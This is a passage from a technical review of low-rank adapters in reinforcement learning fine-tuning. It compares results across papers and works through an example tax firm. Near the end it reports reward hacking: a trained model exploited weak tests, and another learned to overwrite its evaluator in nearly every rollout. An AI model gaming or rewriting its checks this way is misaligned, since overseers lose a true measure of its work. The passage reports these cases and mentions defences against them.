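Gernitis tested that prediction with rewards given per answer, per reasoning step or per token. The per-token reward was based on how likely a larger model found each token. Rank 1 matched full fine-tuning in all three cases, though the runs with a reward per step later collapsed at every rank, for reasons unrelated to the adapter's size. Gernitis concludes that the information argument is wrong and that the limits come from the optimisation.

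That conclusion goes too far, because each run had only 1,600 rollouts of at most 1,536 tokens, or no more than 2.5 million tokens in total. A rank-1 adapter on the similarly sized Qwen2.5-1.5B has 1.15 million weights, according to Tan and colleagues, and can hold about 2.3 million bits at two bits per weight. Even the densest reward, at roughly one bit per token, would barely have filled the adapter, so a proper test would need much longer runs.

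An adapter can also have room for the information and still learn slowly. Tan and colleagues trained their adapters for 16,000 to 256,000 steps to fill them, whereas a typical reinforcement learning run lasts a few hundred. This may be why kalomaze found that low-rank adapters improved more slowly on harder tasks, even though the rewards on those tasks supplied few bits.

### TinyLoRA and its 13 weights

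If rank 1 has room to spare, an even smaller adapter might do. Ordinary LoRA can't go below rank 1, so Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, designed a variant called TinyLoRA. It starts from the singular value decomposition of each frozen matrix, which writes W as UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are input directions, the columns of U are the matching output directions, and Σ lists how strongly W connects each pair. TinyLoRA keeps only the r strongest pairs and computes

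W' = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

Each P is a fixed r by r matrix of random numbers that recombines the strongest directions. Training changes only the u numbers v₁ to vᵤ, each of which sets the strength of one P. Morris and colleagues used r = 2 for their main experiments.

Matrices can also share trained numbers. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers with seven adapted matrices each, so training one number per matrix makes 196 in total. If about 15 matrices share each number, only 13 numbers are needed, and they take up 26 bytes at two bytes each.

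Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in this way on the 7,500 problems of GSM8K, with three passes and four rollouts per problem. The model reached 91% accuracy with 13 trained weights and 95% with 120. Supervised fine-tuning reached only 83% and 84% with adapters of the same sizes.

The result also suggests that the one-bit bound is very loose. The run produced 90,000 rollouts, so under the bound the rewards could have supplied up to 90,000 bits. The adapter's thirteen 16-bit numbers can hold at most 208 bits, less than a four-hundredth of that, and this was enough for a score of 91%.

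How much the model improved is less clear, because the paper gives two different scores for the untrained model. The score is 76% in the text, which would make the gain from 13 weights 15 points. But the main results table lists 88.2% on GSM8K for the untrained 7B model and 76.0% for the untrained 3B model. From 88.2%, the gain would be about three points.

The paper doesn't explain the difference. The 88.2% comes from an earlier study, which may have used another prompt or another way of extracting the answer. If the 7B model scored 76% in Morris and colleagues' set-up, much of the gain may have come from learning to give answers in the expected form. If 88.2% is the right comparison, supervised fine-tuning made the model worse, and its 83% score is weak evidence of how much an adapter of that size can learn.

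The harder tests give better evidence. For these, Morris and colleagues trained the models on 8,523 difficult problems and tested them on six sets, including GSM8K. The last column of the table below gives each adapter's average gain as a percentage of the gain from full fine-tuning. These percentages are approximate because the scores for the untrained and fully fine-tuned models again come from the earlier study.

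| Model | Trained weights | MATH-500 | AIME24 | Average of six tests | Share of full gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 0 | 55.0 | 2.1 | 32.7 | – |
| | 16 | 64.0 | 3.0 | 37.1 | 29% |
| | 252 | 66.4 | 13.3 | 45.0 | 80% |
| | All (3.1 billion) | 69.0 | 15.0 | 48.0 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0 | 64.6 | 3.3 | 40.3 | – |
| | 13 | 74.6 | 16.0 | 50.1 | 66% |
| | 196 | 76.6 | 16.7 | 53.2 | 87% |
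| | All (7.6 billion) | 78.2 | 20.0 | 55.2 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0 | 63.6 | 13.3 | 37.2 | – |
| | 196 | 62.0 | 20.0 | 43.7 | 29% |
| | 392 | 74.8 | 26.7 | 52.8 | 70% |
| | 100,352 | 78.6 | 30.0 | 55.0 | 80% |
| | All (7.6 billion) | 80.2 | 40.0 | 59.5 | 100% |

Training only 13 weights (26 bytes) raised the 7B model's MATH-500 score by ten points, about two thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B more, and even training 100,000 weights achieved only four fifths of that improvement.

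Larger models in the same family needed fewer trained weights to get close to full fine-tuning. Morris and colleagues suggest that models with a trillion weights might need only a handful of trained weights for many tasks, but the largest model they tested had about eight billion weights.

Most users have little reason to go below rank 1, because a rank-1 adapter for an 8B model takes up only about 6 MB. Smaller adapters mainly help people who serve thousands of them at once or send updates over slow connections. TinyLoRA is also less convenient. vLLM, which Morris and colleagues used for sampling, didn't support it, so they had to merge the adapter into the model first.

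### Why supervised fine-tuning usually needs more room

Rank mattered much more in Thinking Machines Lab's supervised experiments than in reinforcement learning. On large datasets of example answers, low-rank adapters kept pace with full fine-tuning at first and then fell behind, apparently because they had run out of capacity. On a small dataset, rank 1 can be enough for supervised training too. With 6,400 examples, mlsquare measured a test loss of 1.849 for rank 1 and 1.846 for full fine-tuning.

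Morris and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce everything in an example answer, including its particular wording and many other details that don't matter to the skill the user wants to teach. In reinforcement learning, irrelevant details appear in both right and wrong rollouts, so their effects tend to cancel over many samples, and the remaining training signal is mostly about the task.

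Tan and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO by training the same rank-4 adapter on 2,000 three-digit additions. Both methods raised accuracy from 77% to about 94%. The supervised adapter stored about 193 bits specific to its training examples, and the GRPO adapter stored about 57.

They then planted secrets in another dataset. One question asked for the code of a certain user, and the answer, such as 49, appeared nowhere except in the training answers. Supervised fine-tuning stored 92% of the information in the two-digit codes, and GRPO stored none. Even when a code appeared 64 times in the data, at most 10 of the model's 1,536 attempts at it were correct, which was too few for the rewards to have much effect. (This doesn't make GRPO safe for private data, since the addition test shows that it can store answers the model often produces.)

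The tax firm should therefore not expect its model to learn new facts from rewards. If a deduction limit changed last month, the model will rarely produce the new figure by chance, so training will have almost no correct answers to reinforce. The firm can put the current rules in the prompt and use rewards to train the model to apply them.

Supervised training doesn't always need a large adapter, however. In *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) first trained a model by reinforcement learning, then trained a second copy of the original model to imitate it. They froze the copy's weights and learned only one vector for each chosen layer, which was added to the layer's output for every question and every token. On most of the mathematics, science, coding and instruction-following tasks, this recovered more than 85% of the gain from reinforcement learning. *Label-free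 steering* (2026) reports training a similar set of vectors, about 100,000 numbers in total, on questions without known answers.

Fixed vectors worked much less well when the imitated model had not come from reinforcement learning. As its answers became less like those of the model learning to imitate it, full fine-tuning did best, LoRA came second and the vectors did worst. The adapter size a user needs therefore seems to depend on how much the desired answers differ from what the model already writes. Reinforcement learning keeps that difference small because the model learns from its own answers. Supervised training on answers similar to the model's own may also need only a small adapter, and Morris and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison might have come out differently if they had used the model's own outputs as examples.

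### Teaching a skill or bringing one out

Twenty-six bytes, enough for 26 letters of plain text, can't hold a method for solving word problems, so the 7B model must already have had most of what it needed. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and that training mainly changed the style of its answers, for example by making them longer. A normal LoRA adapter can hold much more, so this doesn't prove that all reinforcement learning works the same way.

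Morris and colleagues found that Qwen needed about a tenth as many trained weights as Llama to reach the same performance. Llama barely improved with fewer than five trained weights but reached 85% on GSM8K with 500. Qwen may have needed fewer because it had seen similar or identical problems before the experiment.

There is good evidence of this for some tests. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on imperfect rewards, cites an experiment that gave models the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500. Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly filled in the rest of the text for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. A model that has memorized a question may well have memorized its answer too.

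Experiments with random rewards raise further doubts about how much models learn from the rewards. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so the model can't have learned that from them. Llama and OLMo 2, which come from other developers, improved little or got worse. Qwen's gains also largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's release.

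Researchers disagree about how random rewards can help. Such rewards raise an answer's probability about as often as they lower it, so the effects should cancel. One explanation is that clipping makes training favour what the model already tends to do, which for Qwen includes reasoning in computer code. The experiments in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) used training data that probably didn't overlap with Qwen's, and the paper compares the effect to that of methods that simply make a model more confident.

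Other papers emphasise memorisation. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports signs that both Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-8B have memorised test problems, but no such signs in Llama or OLMo. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) adds that some of the gain may simply come from the model getting used to the official chat format. Qwen's base models do much worse on prompts in that format, so a test that uses it underestimates what they can do before training.

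Memorised answers and lucky rewards don't seem to explain everything. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), two versions of OLMo 2 started from identical LoRA weights and trained on the same stored rollouts and random rewards, but got different results, so the difference must lie in the models themselves. The question remains open, but gains on an old public test are weak evidence that a model has learned something new, especially if the model is a Qwen.

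This affects the 13-weight result more than Thinking Machines Lab's rank-1 result. The 13-weight result depends heavily on Qwen, whereas Thinking Machines Lab used Llama for its tests on GSM8K and MATH.

Other research compares models before and after training by giving them many attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Work cited in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) found that reinforcement learning improves pass@1, but that base models catch up when k is large. This suggests that training mostly makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already find occasionally.

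GRPO's need for at least one correct rollout per problem suggests the same limit. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts that standard training has this limit but argues that a suitable sequence of problems can take a model further. Skills learned on problems the model can barely solve might help it solve others that it couldn't before. So the limit may apply more to a single run on a fixed set of questions than to reinforcement learning in general.

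Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) make the strongest case that a very small adapter can hold new abilities, in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.5-4B with a rank-64 adapter in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and writing database queries. They then trained a TinyLoRA adapter to imitate each trained model and compressed it to between about 3,400 and 8,000 bits, or at most one kilobyte. The compressed adapters kept 84% to 97% of the larger ones' accuracy. On database queries, accuracy rose from about 4% to 64%.

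Zhu and colleagues conclude that the training gave the model new capabilities. But a kilobyte is too small to hold a query language, and the low starting score may have had another cause. The task required the model to put its final query inside special tags, and an answer without them failed however good the query was. The small adapters were also trained by imitation, which worked better than training them directly by reward. The experiment shows that a tiny adapter can provide most of a large gain, but it doesn't show that training the adapter directly by reward would achieve this.

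What Zhu and colleagues do establish is that the gains carry over to new questions of the same kind. An adapter of b bits can memorise only so much, so its accuracy on new questions can't be much lower than on its m training questions. Leaving out some smaller terms, the possible drop is at most

√(b × ln 2 / 2m)

with high probability. For their general-knowledge adapter, with 3,710 bits and 438,908 questions, this is about five percentage points. For the tax firm's 400 questions, the same adapter would give a figure above 100 points, which guarantees nothing. The firm will learn much more from the 100 questions it has held back.

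Those questions are also better evidence than a public benchmark, because a model is unlikely to have seen private client questions during pretraining. When the firm tries the untrained model, it can also count how many questions the model gets right at least once over several attempts. In Gernitis's experiment, the untrained model solved 53.5% of MATH-500 problems within four attempts and 64.2% within eight. After training by reward, it solved about 55% of the held-out problems at the first attempt. The two tests differed, but the results suggest that a handful of attempts per question can give the firm a rough idea of what a short run might achieve.

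## Where low-rank reinforcement learning breaks down

Several papers contradict the finding that LoRA matches full fine-tuning even at rank 1. In one, ordinary LoRA left a model performing about as well as it did before training. In another, accuracy fell from 73% at rank 64 to 5% at rank 128. PiSSA, a variant of LoRA, reduced a competent mathematics model's score to almost zero. Badly matched learning rates, short runs and low-precision number formats probably explain much but not all of these failures.

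### LoRA and its variants on one small model

In *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared more than 12 parameter-efficient methods for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Their main experiments used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had already learned to reason by imitating a larger one. They trained it for 1,024 steps on about 17,400 mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, then tested it on six other sets of problems.

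The table shows some of the results. The averages Yin and colleagues report don't match the means of the six scores beside them, so the last column gives those means as well.

| Method | What it does | Printed average | Mean of six scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | 40.5 | 36.6 |
| Full fine-tuning | Trains every weight | 44.9 | 38.8 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | Trains A and B | 42.5 | 36.6 |
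| LoRA, rank 16 | Same | 43.9 | 37.8 |
| LoRA, rank 1 | Same | 40.5 | 34.5 |
| DoRA | Trains the length and direction of each column separately | 46.6 | 40.6 |
| LoRA+ | Uses a higher learning rate for B than for A | 43.9 | 38.0 |
| VeRA | Freezes random A and B, trains only scaling factors | 40.7 | 34.9 |
| MiLoRA | Starts from the weakest singular directions of W | 18.0 | 13.3 |
| PiSSA | Starts from the strongest singular directions of W | 0.2 | 0.1 |

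Yin and colleagues conclude that people should "stop using LoRA for RLVR training" and use DoRA or a similar variant instead. They also conclude that very small adapters can't learn complex reasoning.

The results are too noisy to support either conclusion well. Full fine-tuning raised the mean of the six scores by only 2.2 points over the untrained model, so LoRA had little gain to match. Rank 16 did better than rank 32. Rank-32 LoRA also dropped to 40.5, the same score as rank 1, when Yin and colleagues used plain GRPO instead of DAPO, the GRPO variant in their other runs. They call the differences between training rules insignificant, so it is hard to see why an equal drop at rank 1 should prove a lack of capacity.

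Limited adapter capacity is also an unlikely cause. A rank-1 adapter for a model of this size can hold about 2.3 million bits. Training ran for 1,024 steps with a batch size of 128, so the rewards provided at most about 131,000 bits, or about a million if each batch contained 128 problems with eight rollouts each.

The case for DoRA is weaker on a larger model. DoRA computes

W' = m × (W + BA) / ‖W + BA‖

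where ‖W + BA‖ is the length of each column and m is a trained list of new lengths. This lets training change a column's length without changing its direction, which is harder with LoRA. On a 7B version of the model, however, DoRA averaged 55.0 and LoRA 54.8. LoRA+ did slightly better than both, with 55.5. Yin and colleagues didn't report full fine-tuning at that size.

### The learning rate

Yin and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00001 for every method. Since LoRA usually needs about ten times the rate of full fine-tuning, a shared rate puts one of the two at a disadvantage. They also tried a lower rate for LoRA, but not a higher one.

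Two of the paper's variants give some indication of what a higher learning rate might have done. LoRA+, which raises the rate for B, beat ordinary LoRA at both model sizes. rsLoRA multiplies BA by α/√r instead of α/r. With the paper's settings, this raises the multiplier from 2 to 11.3, which should act somewhat like a higher learning rate, but rsLoRA scored only 42.3. That result may be a mistake, because the rsLoRA scores are identical to those for ordinary LoRA in another table. One of the two rows is probably mislabeled.

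In *Growing and Transferring Pathways for LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Tian, Li and Wang (2026) used a higher learning rate for LoRA (0.00001) than for full fine-tuning (0.000001), but LoRA still did worse on MATH-500 for all five models they trained. Qwen2.5-7B scored 75.0% after full fine-tuning and 65.7% after LoRA, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 67.0% and 58.0%. The gap was largest for FineMath-Llama-3B, which scored 34.7% and 17.7%.

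So a tenfold difference in learning rates does not guarantee that LoRA will keep up. But Tian and colleagues took their rates from general guidelines and didn't tune them for each model, so their LoRA runs may just have been slow. In a separate experiment, they moved a trained adapter to Qwen2.5-7B and continued training. Its score rose steadily from 34.8% to 41.5% over 100 steps and was still rising at the end.

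Thinking Machines Lab, mlsquare and Gernitis each tuned the learning rates for LoRA and full fine-tuning separately and found that rank-1 LoRA performed about as well as full fine-tuning. Yin and colleagues used the same rate for both, so this probably explains part of the gap they found, but measuring how much would require rerunning their experiment with higher LoRA rates.

Tian and colleagues also got the opposite result for DoRA, which did worse than LoRA on MATH-500 for all five models. They traced this to their program rounding each column length to bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, before using it, even though it kept a more precise copy. Between 1 and 2, bfloat16 values are 1/128 (about 0.0078) apart, so a column length of 1 has to grow by about 0.0039 before its rounded value changes. The optimiser moved the value by about the learning rate, 0.00001, per step, so this growth would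 take about 390 steps in the same direction, out of 500 in the whole run. Anyone who tries DoRA should keep its column lengths in 32 bits throughout.

Another approach is to use LoRA for most matrices and train the rest in full. *Hybrid-LoRA* (Zhang, Zhu and Lee, 2026) runs a short LoRA trial to find the matrices where the adapter affects the results least, then fully trains those, up to 10% of the weights considered. With GRPO, this brought Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to 80.2% on MATH-500, compared with 80.6% for full fine-tuning. But the results include no ordinary LoRA run, so they don't show how much the method improves on LoRA alone.

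### High ranks that don't start learning

*Structure Over Scale* (Kazakov and Javat, 2026) reports a more severe failure at high ranks. Kazakov and Javat trained the base version of Qwen3-8B for one pass over DeepMath-Hard, the 5,399 hardest problems in the DeepMath set. Each step used 64 rollouts, eight for each of eight problems. Accuracy was 79.3% at ranks 1 and 4, between 76% and 78% at ranks 8 to 32, and 73.1% at rank 64. It was 4.7% at rank 128 and 2.3% at rank 256, a failure they call rank collapse.

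They then tried larger batches, in case noisy updates were to blame:

| Method | 64 rollouts per step (674 steps) | 128 rollouts (337 steps) | 256 rollouts (168 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 8 | 78.1% | 64.0% | 20.3% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 73.1% | 8.7% | 6.0% |
| LoRA, rank 128 | 4.7% | 4.1% | 3.3% |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 2.3% | 3.2% | 3.5% |
| DoRA, rank 16 | 84.0% | 67.6% | 22.5% |
| QuanTA | 84.0% | 72.2% | 65.8% |

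(QuanTA builds its update from several small blocks of numbers, so that 35 million trained weights can change a matrix in many more directions than a LoRA adapter of that size.)

Larger batches made the results worse, but they also reduced the number of training steps, because each run still made only one pass through the problems. With 256 rollouts per step, rank-8 LoRA and DoRA were still improving when the run ended. The adapters of rank 64 and above never began to learn and stayed near the floor throughout, so "collapse" is a misleading word for what happened to them.

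A slow start might explain this. Kazakov and Javat used the same α and the same peak learning rate at every rank, and kalomaze found that high-rank adapters learn more slowly at first when α is fixed. The learning rate rose during the first tenth of the run and then fell to 15% of its peak, so an adapter that started late had to learn while the learning rate was falling. But Thinking Machines Lab saw no such delay at high ranks and trained the same base model at rank 128 without a collapse. Kazakov and Javat accept that tuning the settings for each rank could move the boundary.

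More rollouts per problem didn't solve the problem either. With 16 instead of eight, accuracy at rank 256 rose only to 6.6%.

Kazakov and Javat lowered the learning rate during training to prevent another failure. With a constant rate, a QuanTA run improved until about step 200 and then lost nearly all its reward by step 280. They report that constant rates made every method fail at this batch size. Thinking Machines Lab used constant rates with larger batches and didn't have this problem.

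The full rank sweep used only one random seed, which determines details like the order of the problems and the sampled answers. Kazakov and Javat repeated the most important runs with a second seed. Rank 64 again worked with 64 rollouts per step, reaching 73.8%, and again failed with 128 and 256. The failure at high rank is therefore unlikely to be due to chance.

The smaller differences are much less certain. With three seeds, DoRA scored 84.0%, 76.6% and 62.5%, and full fine-tuning scored 77.3%, 77.7% and 64.5%, so an eight-point gap between DoRA and LoRA on one seed is weak evidence that DoRA is better. Kazakov and Javat tested DoRA only up to rank 64, where LoRA still worked, so DoRA might also fail at rank 128.

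High scores on DeepMath-Hard also carried over poorly to other problems. The fully fine-tuned model that scored 77.3% on DeepMath-Hard got 1.35% on 60 problems from AIME 2025 and 2026, while the LoRA, DoRA and QuanTA models got 10% to 11%. This may be partly because the DeepMath-Hard scores, at least for the largest batch, are the final accuracies on the training rollouts.

Llama 3.1 8B hardly learned anything from DeepMath-Hard. Its best score was 2.7% with LoRA and 3.9% with QuanTA. Apertus 8B, an independently developed model, did about as badly. Kazakov and Javat suggest that the amount of pretraining determines which adapters work. Qwen3's pretraining used about 36 trillion tokens, compared with about 15 trillion for each of the other two models. Qwen3's matrices also spread their strength more evenly over many singular directions.

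A simpler explanation is that the problems were too hard for Llama, so training had almost no correct answers to reinforce. Llama could still learn formatting from the rewards, since a well-formatted wrong answer earned up to 0.75 points. On the easier MATH problems, Llama averaged 30.2% with rank-16 LoRA over three seeds. Qwen may also have seen more problems like these in pretraining. Kazakov and Javat acknowledge that comparing three models with different designs and training data can't establish the cause.

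### Which weights reinforcement learning changes

Other papers examine the weights to explain why some adapters suit reinforcement learning better than others. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after full fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights effectively unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

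Training only the weights that had changed was enough to reproduce the result. Mukherjee and colleagues retrained the original model with the same data and settings, updating only those weights. The new model was almost identical to the first and scored 72.2% on MATH-500, compared with 69.8% for the first.

The sparsity of these changes doesn't explain why a small adapter is enough, because a sparse change can still have high rank. LoRA can change every entry of a matrix, but only in a few independent directions. Mukherjee and colleagues found changes in a minority of entries, but these spanned more than 99% of the possible directions. This needn't be a problem for LoRA, because a direction counts toward the rank even if it contributes very little to the total change.

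Rounding causes part of the sparsity. Models usually store their weights in bfloat16, where neighboring values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. A weight of 0.02 therefore has to move by about half that gap, 0.00006, before its stored value changes. At a learning rate of 0.000001, that takes around 60 steps in the same direction. The trainer keeps a more precise copy of the weights, where small changes can add up, but many never become large enough to change the stored model.

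Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, repeated the measurement with a test that allows for this spacing. They found that 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% to 19% after supervised fine-tuning. When they raised the learning rate enough to push small changes past the rounding threshold, most of the sparsity disappeared.

But rounding doesn't explain why the visible changes occur in similar places. Zhu and colleagues compared five models that started from the same weights but trained on different data, some with different training rules. For each pair, they counted the weights that changed in both models as a share of those that changed in either. In the layer they report figures for, this share averaged 55% to 60%, depending on the matrix, compared with the 37% to 47% expected by chance.

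They explain this through the structure of the original model. Reinforcement learning changes the policy only a little at each step, because it learns from the model's own answers and usually limits the size of the update. If K is the limit on the change in the policy, measured as a KL divergence, then the change in the weights is approximately bounded by

‖ΔW‖ ≤ √(2K/μ)

where μ is a lower bound on how strongly the policy reacts to changes in the weights. A small ΔW can't do much to the strongest singular directions of a matrix. In particular, no singular value σₖ can move by more than the size of the update:

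|σₖ(W + ΔW) − σₖ(W)| ≤ ‖ΔW‖

Training then tends to use directions that matter less to the model's existing behaviour. The evidence that reinforcement learning avoids the main directions comes from experiments. The inequalities alone don't prove it, since they would hold for any small update, including a supervised one.

In the most direct test, Zhu and colleagues rewrote the weights in parts of two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base without changing what the model computed, then trained it again. In the rewritten layers, the weights that training changed overlapped with those changed in an ordinary run only as much as chance would predict, while the overlap stayed high in the other layers. So the way a model stores its abilities affects where training changes its weights.

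The researchers also tried training only some of the weights. Progress was slowest when they trained only the half most closely tied to the strongest singular directions. Training about 70% of the weights, chosen because they were small or not closely tied to those directions, gave almost the same results as training all of them.

This could explain why PiSSA fails. PiSSA takes the r strongest singular directions out of W, puts them into the adapter as starting values A₀ and B₀, and freezes the rest:

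W' = (W − B₀A₀) + BA

Training can then only change the model through the part that reinforcement learning would normally leave alone. (PiSSA also has a practical drawback. Switching off the adapter no longer gives the original model, so a trainer can't get the reference probabilities that way.)

Zhu and colleagues compared PiSSA with LoRA on the 1.5B model that Yin and colleagues used, at three ranks and three learning rates. PiSSA had no clear advantage and often collapsed at the higher learning rates, where LoRA was more stable. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, PiSSA collapsed even at 0.00001, the lowest learning rate Zhu and colleagues tested, but Yin and colleagues' run was five times as long.

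MiLoRA's results fit this account less well. It starts from the weakest singular directions, which should suit reinforcement learning, yet its average fell to 18.0. Yin and colleagues argue that its starting values are so close to zero that the gradients soon pull it back towards the strongest directions. But this can't be the full explanation, because BA starts at exactly zero in ordinary LoRA, which doesn't fail.

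Step size may also contribute to PiSSA's collapse. Its A and B matrices both start well away from zero, so changes to either affect the model immediately. In LoRA, changes to A have almost no effect until B has grown. A learning rate that works for LoRA could therefore be too high for PiSSA, which would fit the finding that PiSSA fails mostly at higher rates. Whatever the cause, users have little reason to choose either PiSSA or MiLoRA for reinforcement learning.

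### Denser feedback

Gernitis compared rewards per answer, per step and per token, but the runs were too short to show whether denser rewards need a higher rank. They were also limited to one small model, as part of a student's solo course project. They are more useful as an example of how denser rewards can make training unstable.

For the step-by-step rewards, a separate model without access to the correct answer scored each line of the solution on whether it looked like part of a correct path. The trainer gave each token the sum of the normalised scores from that point on, so a solution with many lines could get very large advantages. Accuracy rose from 37.5% to a peak of 46–51%, depending on the rank. It then fell to almost zero, with both LoRA and full fine-tuning, as the model wrote more and more steps and stopped giving a final answer.

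The token-by-token rewards came from Qwen3-8B, a larger model that acted as a teacher. Each token's reward was

log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

which is positive if the teacher finds the token more likely than the student does. These answers also grew longer, but training remained stable. Gernitis didn't add up the token rewards, so the advantages stayed at a normal size, and the teacher's long solutions did end in an answer. Accuracy reached about 43%, compared with about 52% for the simple right-or-wrong reward, which was the only one of the three to check the answer.

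Denser rewards could still fill a small adapter in a longer training run. If the tax firm used a teacher model to score every token, its 9,600 rollouts of perhaps 500 tokens each would produce 4.8 million scores. At one bit per score, they would fill most of the six million bits a rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B can hold. Rank 16 would leave plenty of room and cost little more.

### Defaults and warning signs

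These papers did not test LoRA on models with more than about eight billion weights or on long agent tasks. Zhu and colleagues examined agents that other groups had trained to search the web, fix software or shop online, and found that the weight changes again avoided the main singular directions. This suggests that LoRA might work for agents too, but it isn't a test of LoRA. Yin and colleagues list longer training and tasks with several turns as future work.

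For a run of ordinary size, LoRA with its standard starting values is still the best default. A rank of 8 to 32 on all layers avoids the doubts about rank 1 and the failures at rank 128. With small batches, the user should let the learning rate rise briefly at the start and then fall. DoRA is a reasonable second choice if LoRA gives poor results, but it was slower in Kazakov and Javat's rank-16 runs, taking 15.6 hours compared with 12.4 for LoRA.

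The number of steps also matters. The tax firm's three passes take only 75 steps, fewer than the 168 that were too few for rank-8 LoRA in Kazakov and Javat's experiment. The model in that experiment had to learn the answer format from scratch, so the firm could get by with fewer steps if it starts from a model that already follows instructions. It could also use eight questions per step instead of 16, which would double the steps to 150 but make each update noisier.

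A reward that stays flat from the start suggests the adapter isn't learning. If the groups contain a mix of right and wrong answers, the user can try a higher learning rate or a lower rank. If the reward rises and then falls sharply, the learning rate is probably too high for that stage of the run, and the user can resume from an adapter saved before the fall at a lower rate.

Answer length can give an earlier warning than accuracy. In Gernitis's step-by-step runs, the spread of the advantages peaked around step 28, at about nine times the normal level. The answers reached the length limit around step 70, and accuracy collapsed at about step 79. A user should track the spread of the advantages, the share of answers cut off at the limit and the share without a final answer. The training reward can fail to show this kind of collapse, because a grader that gives higher scores to long solutions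 will keep rewarding them. The tax firm should therefore also set aside some of its training questions and test the model on them every 10 or 20 steps.

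## What the user must supply as a reward

Reinforcement learning fine-tuning needs prompts like those the model will get in use and a grader that can score answers no one has seen before. A tax firm could have ten years of client letters, internal memos and court rulings and still be unable to train a model this way, because a document doesn't contain a question for the model to answer or a rule for telling good answers from bad ones. The grader has to work without a person because the model writes new answers at every step. Three passes through the firm's 400 training questions produce 9,600 rollouts, and an accountant who spent two minutes on each would need 320 hours.

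Documents are still useful as raw material. An accountant can turn an old letter into a question with a checked answer, and a grader can use the text of a tax rule to judge an explanation. Someone has to prepare this material, and the amount of work depends on the kind of grader.

### Exact match

The simplest grader, a program that checks for an exact match, needs a reference answer for every prompt and a fixed place to look for the model's answer. Its most common mistake is to reject correct answers written in an unexpected form. If the reference answer is 3,200, a naive program will reject "3200.00" and "3.2k". *Checking the Checkers* cites an audit in which 38.5% of the 226,000 answers a checker had rejected were correct. In mathematics, rule-based checkers almost never accept a wrong answer, but they reject 7% to 14% of correct ones. On general science questions, they reject 42% to 65%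 of correct answers.

The firm can avoid most of this by telling the model to put its figure in a separate field, and by converting that figure and the correct one to plain numbers before comparing them. It should also set tolerances carefully. One checker in the review accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct number was 10,000 or more, which may be fine for an estimate but not for a tax return that has to balance.

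The answers on file can also be wrong. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen et al., 2026) replaced some of the correct answers in the training data with the model's own most frequent wrong answers. With up to 30% of the answers replaced, most models did about as well as with clean data. In mathematics and science, Qwen models tolerated up to 70%, while Llama models got worse once 50% were replaced. A few mistakes by the firm's accountants are therefore unlikely to ruin a training run. A change in the law is a bigger risk, because it makes a whole category of old answers wrong in the same way, and the model can learn the outdated rule from them.

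### Tests and simulators

If the model writes code, a program can run the code and test it. If the model works as an agent, the user can build a simulator, such as a copy of the firm's filing software. The agent fills in a tax return there, and a program checks the saved form. Both need an environment that is safe to run thousands of times.

Tests tend to fail by accepting wrong answers whose errors they don't cover. *Checking the Checkers* reports that when HumanEval, a set of programming problems, was given 80 times as many tests, measured success rates fell by as much as 29%. In a set of logic puzzles where the checker examined only the predicted labels, one trained model listed labels instead of finding the underlying rule on up to 74% of the hard tasks. But models don't exploit every gap. In another experiment, weak tests inflated the training reward by 8 points without changing accuracy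 on new problems.

An agent that can edit files may also be able to edit the test. In one experiment, a small model learned to overwrite its evaluator in 99.9% of rollouts and solved only 1.2% of the problems. The user should keep the tests and expected results where the agent can't reach them. In one set of agent tasks, hardening the graders cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing the agents' success.

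### Model judges and rubrics

A letter of advice can be right in many different wordings, so a program can't check it by comparing strings. The usual solution is a judge, a separate language model that reads each rollout and checks it against a rubric, a written list of criteria with weights. If all the criteria describe things the answer should do,

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

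Suppose the rubric for the question about the inherited field gives 5 points for saying that the sale is taxable, 3 for using the field's value at the date of inheritance and 2 for mentioning the filing deadline. A letter that meets only the first and last criteria scores 7 out of 10, or 0.7.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often judges get individual criteria wrong by comparing five judges with the majority verdict of three stronger models. The figures are shares of all verdicts.

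| Judge | Medical: wrongly credited | Medical: wrongly rejected | Science: wrongly credited | Science: wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4% | 3.0% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
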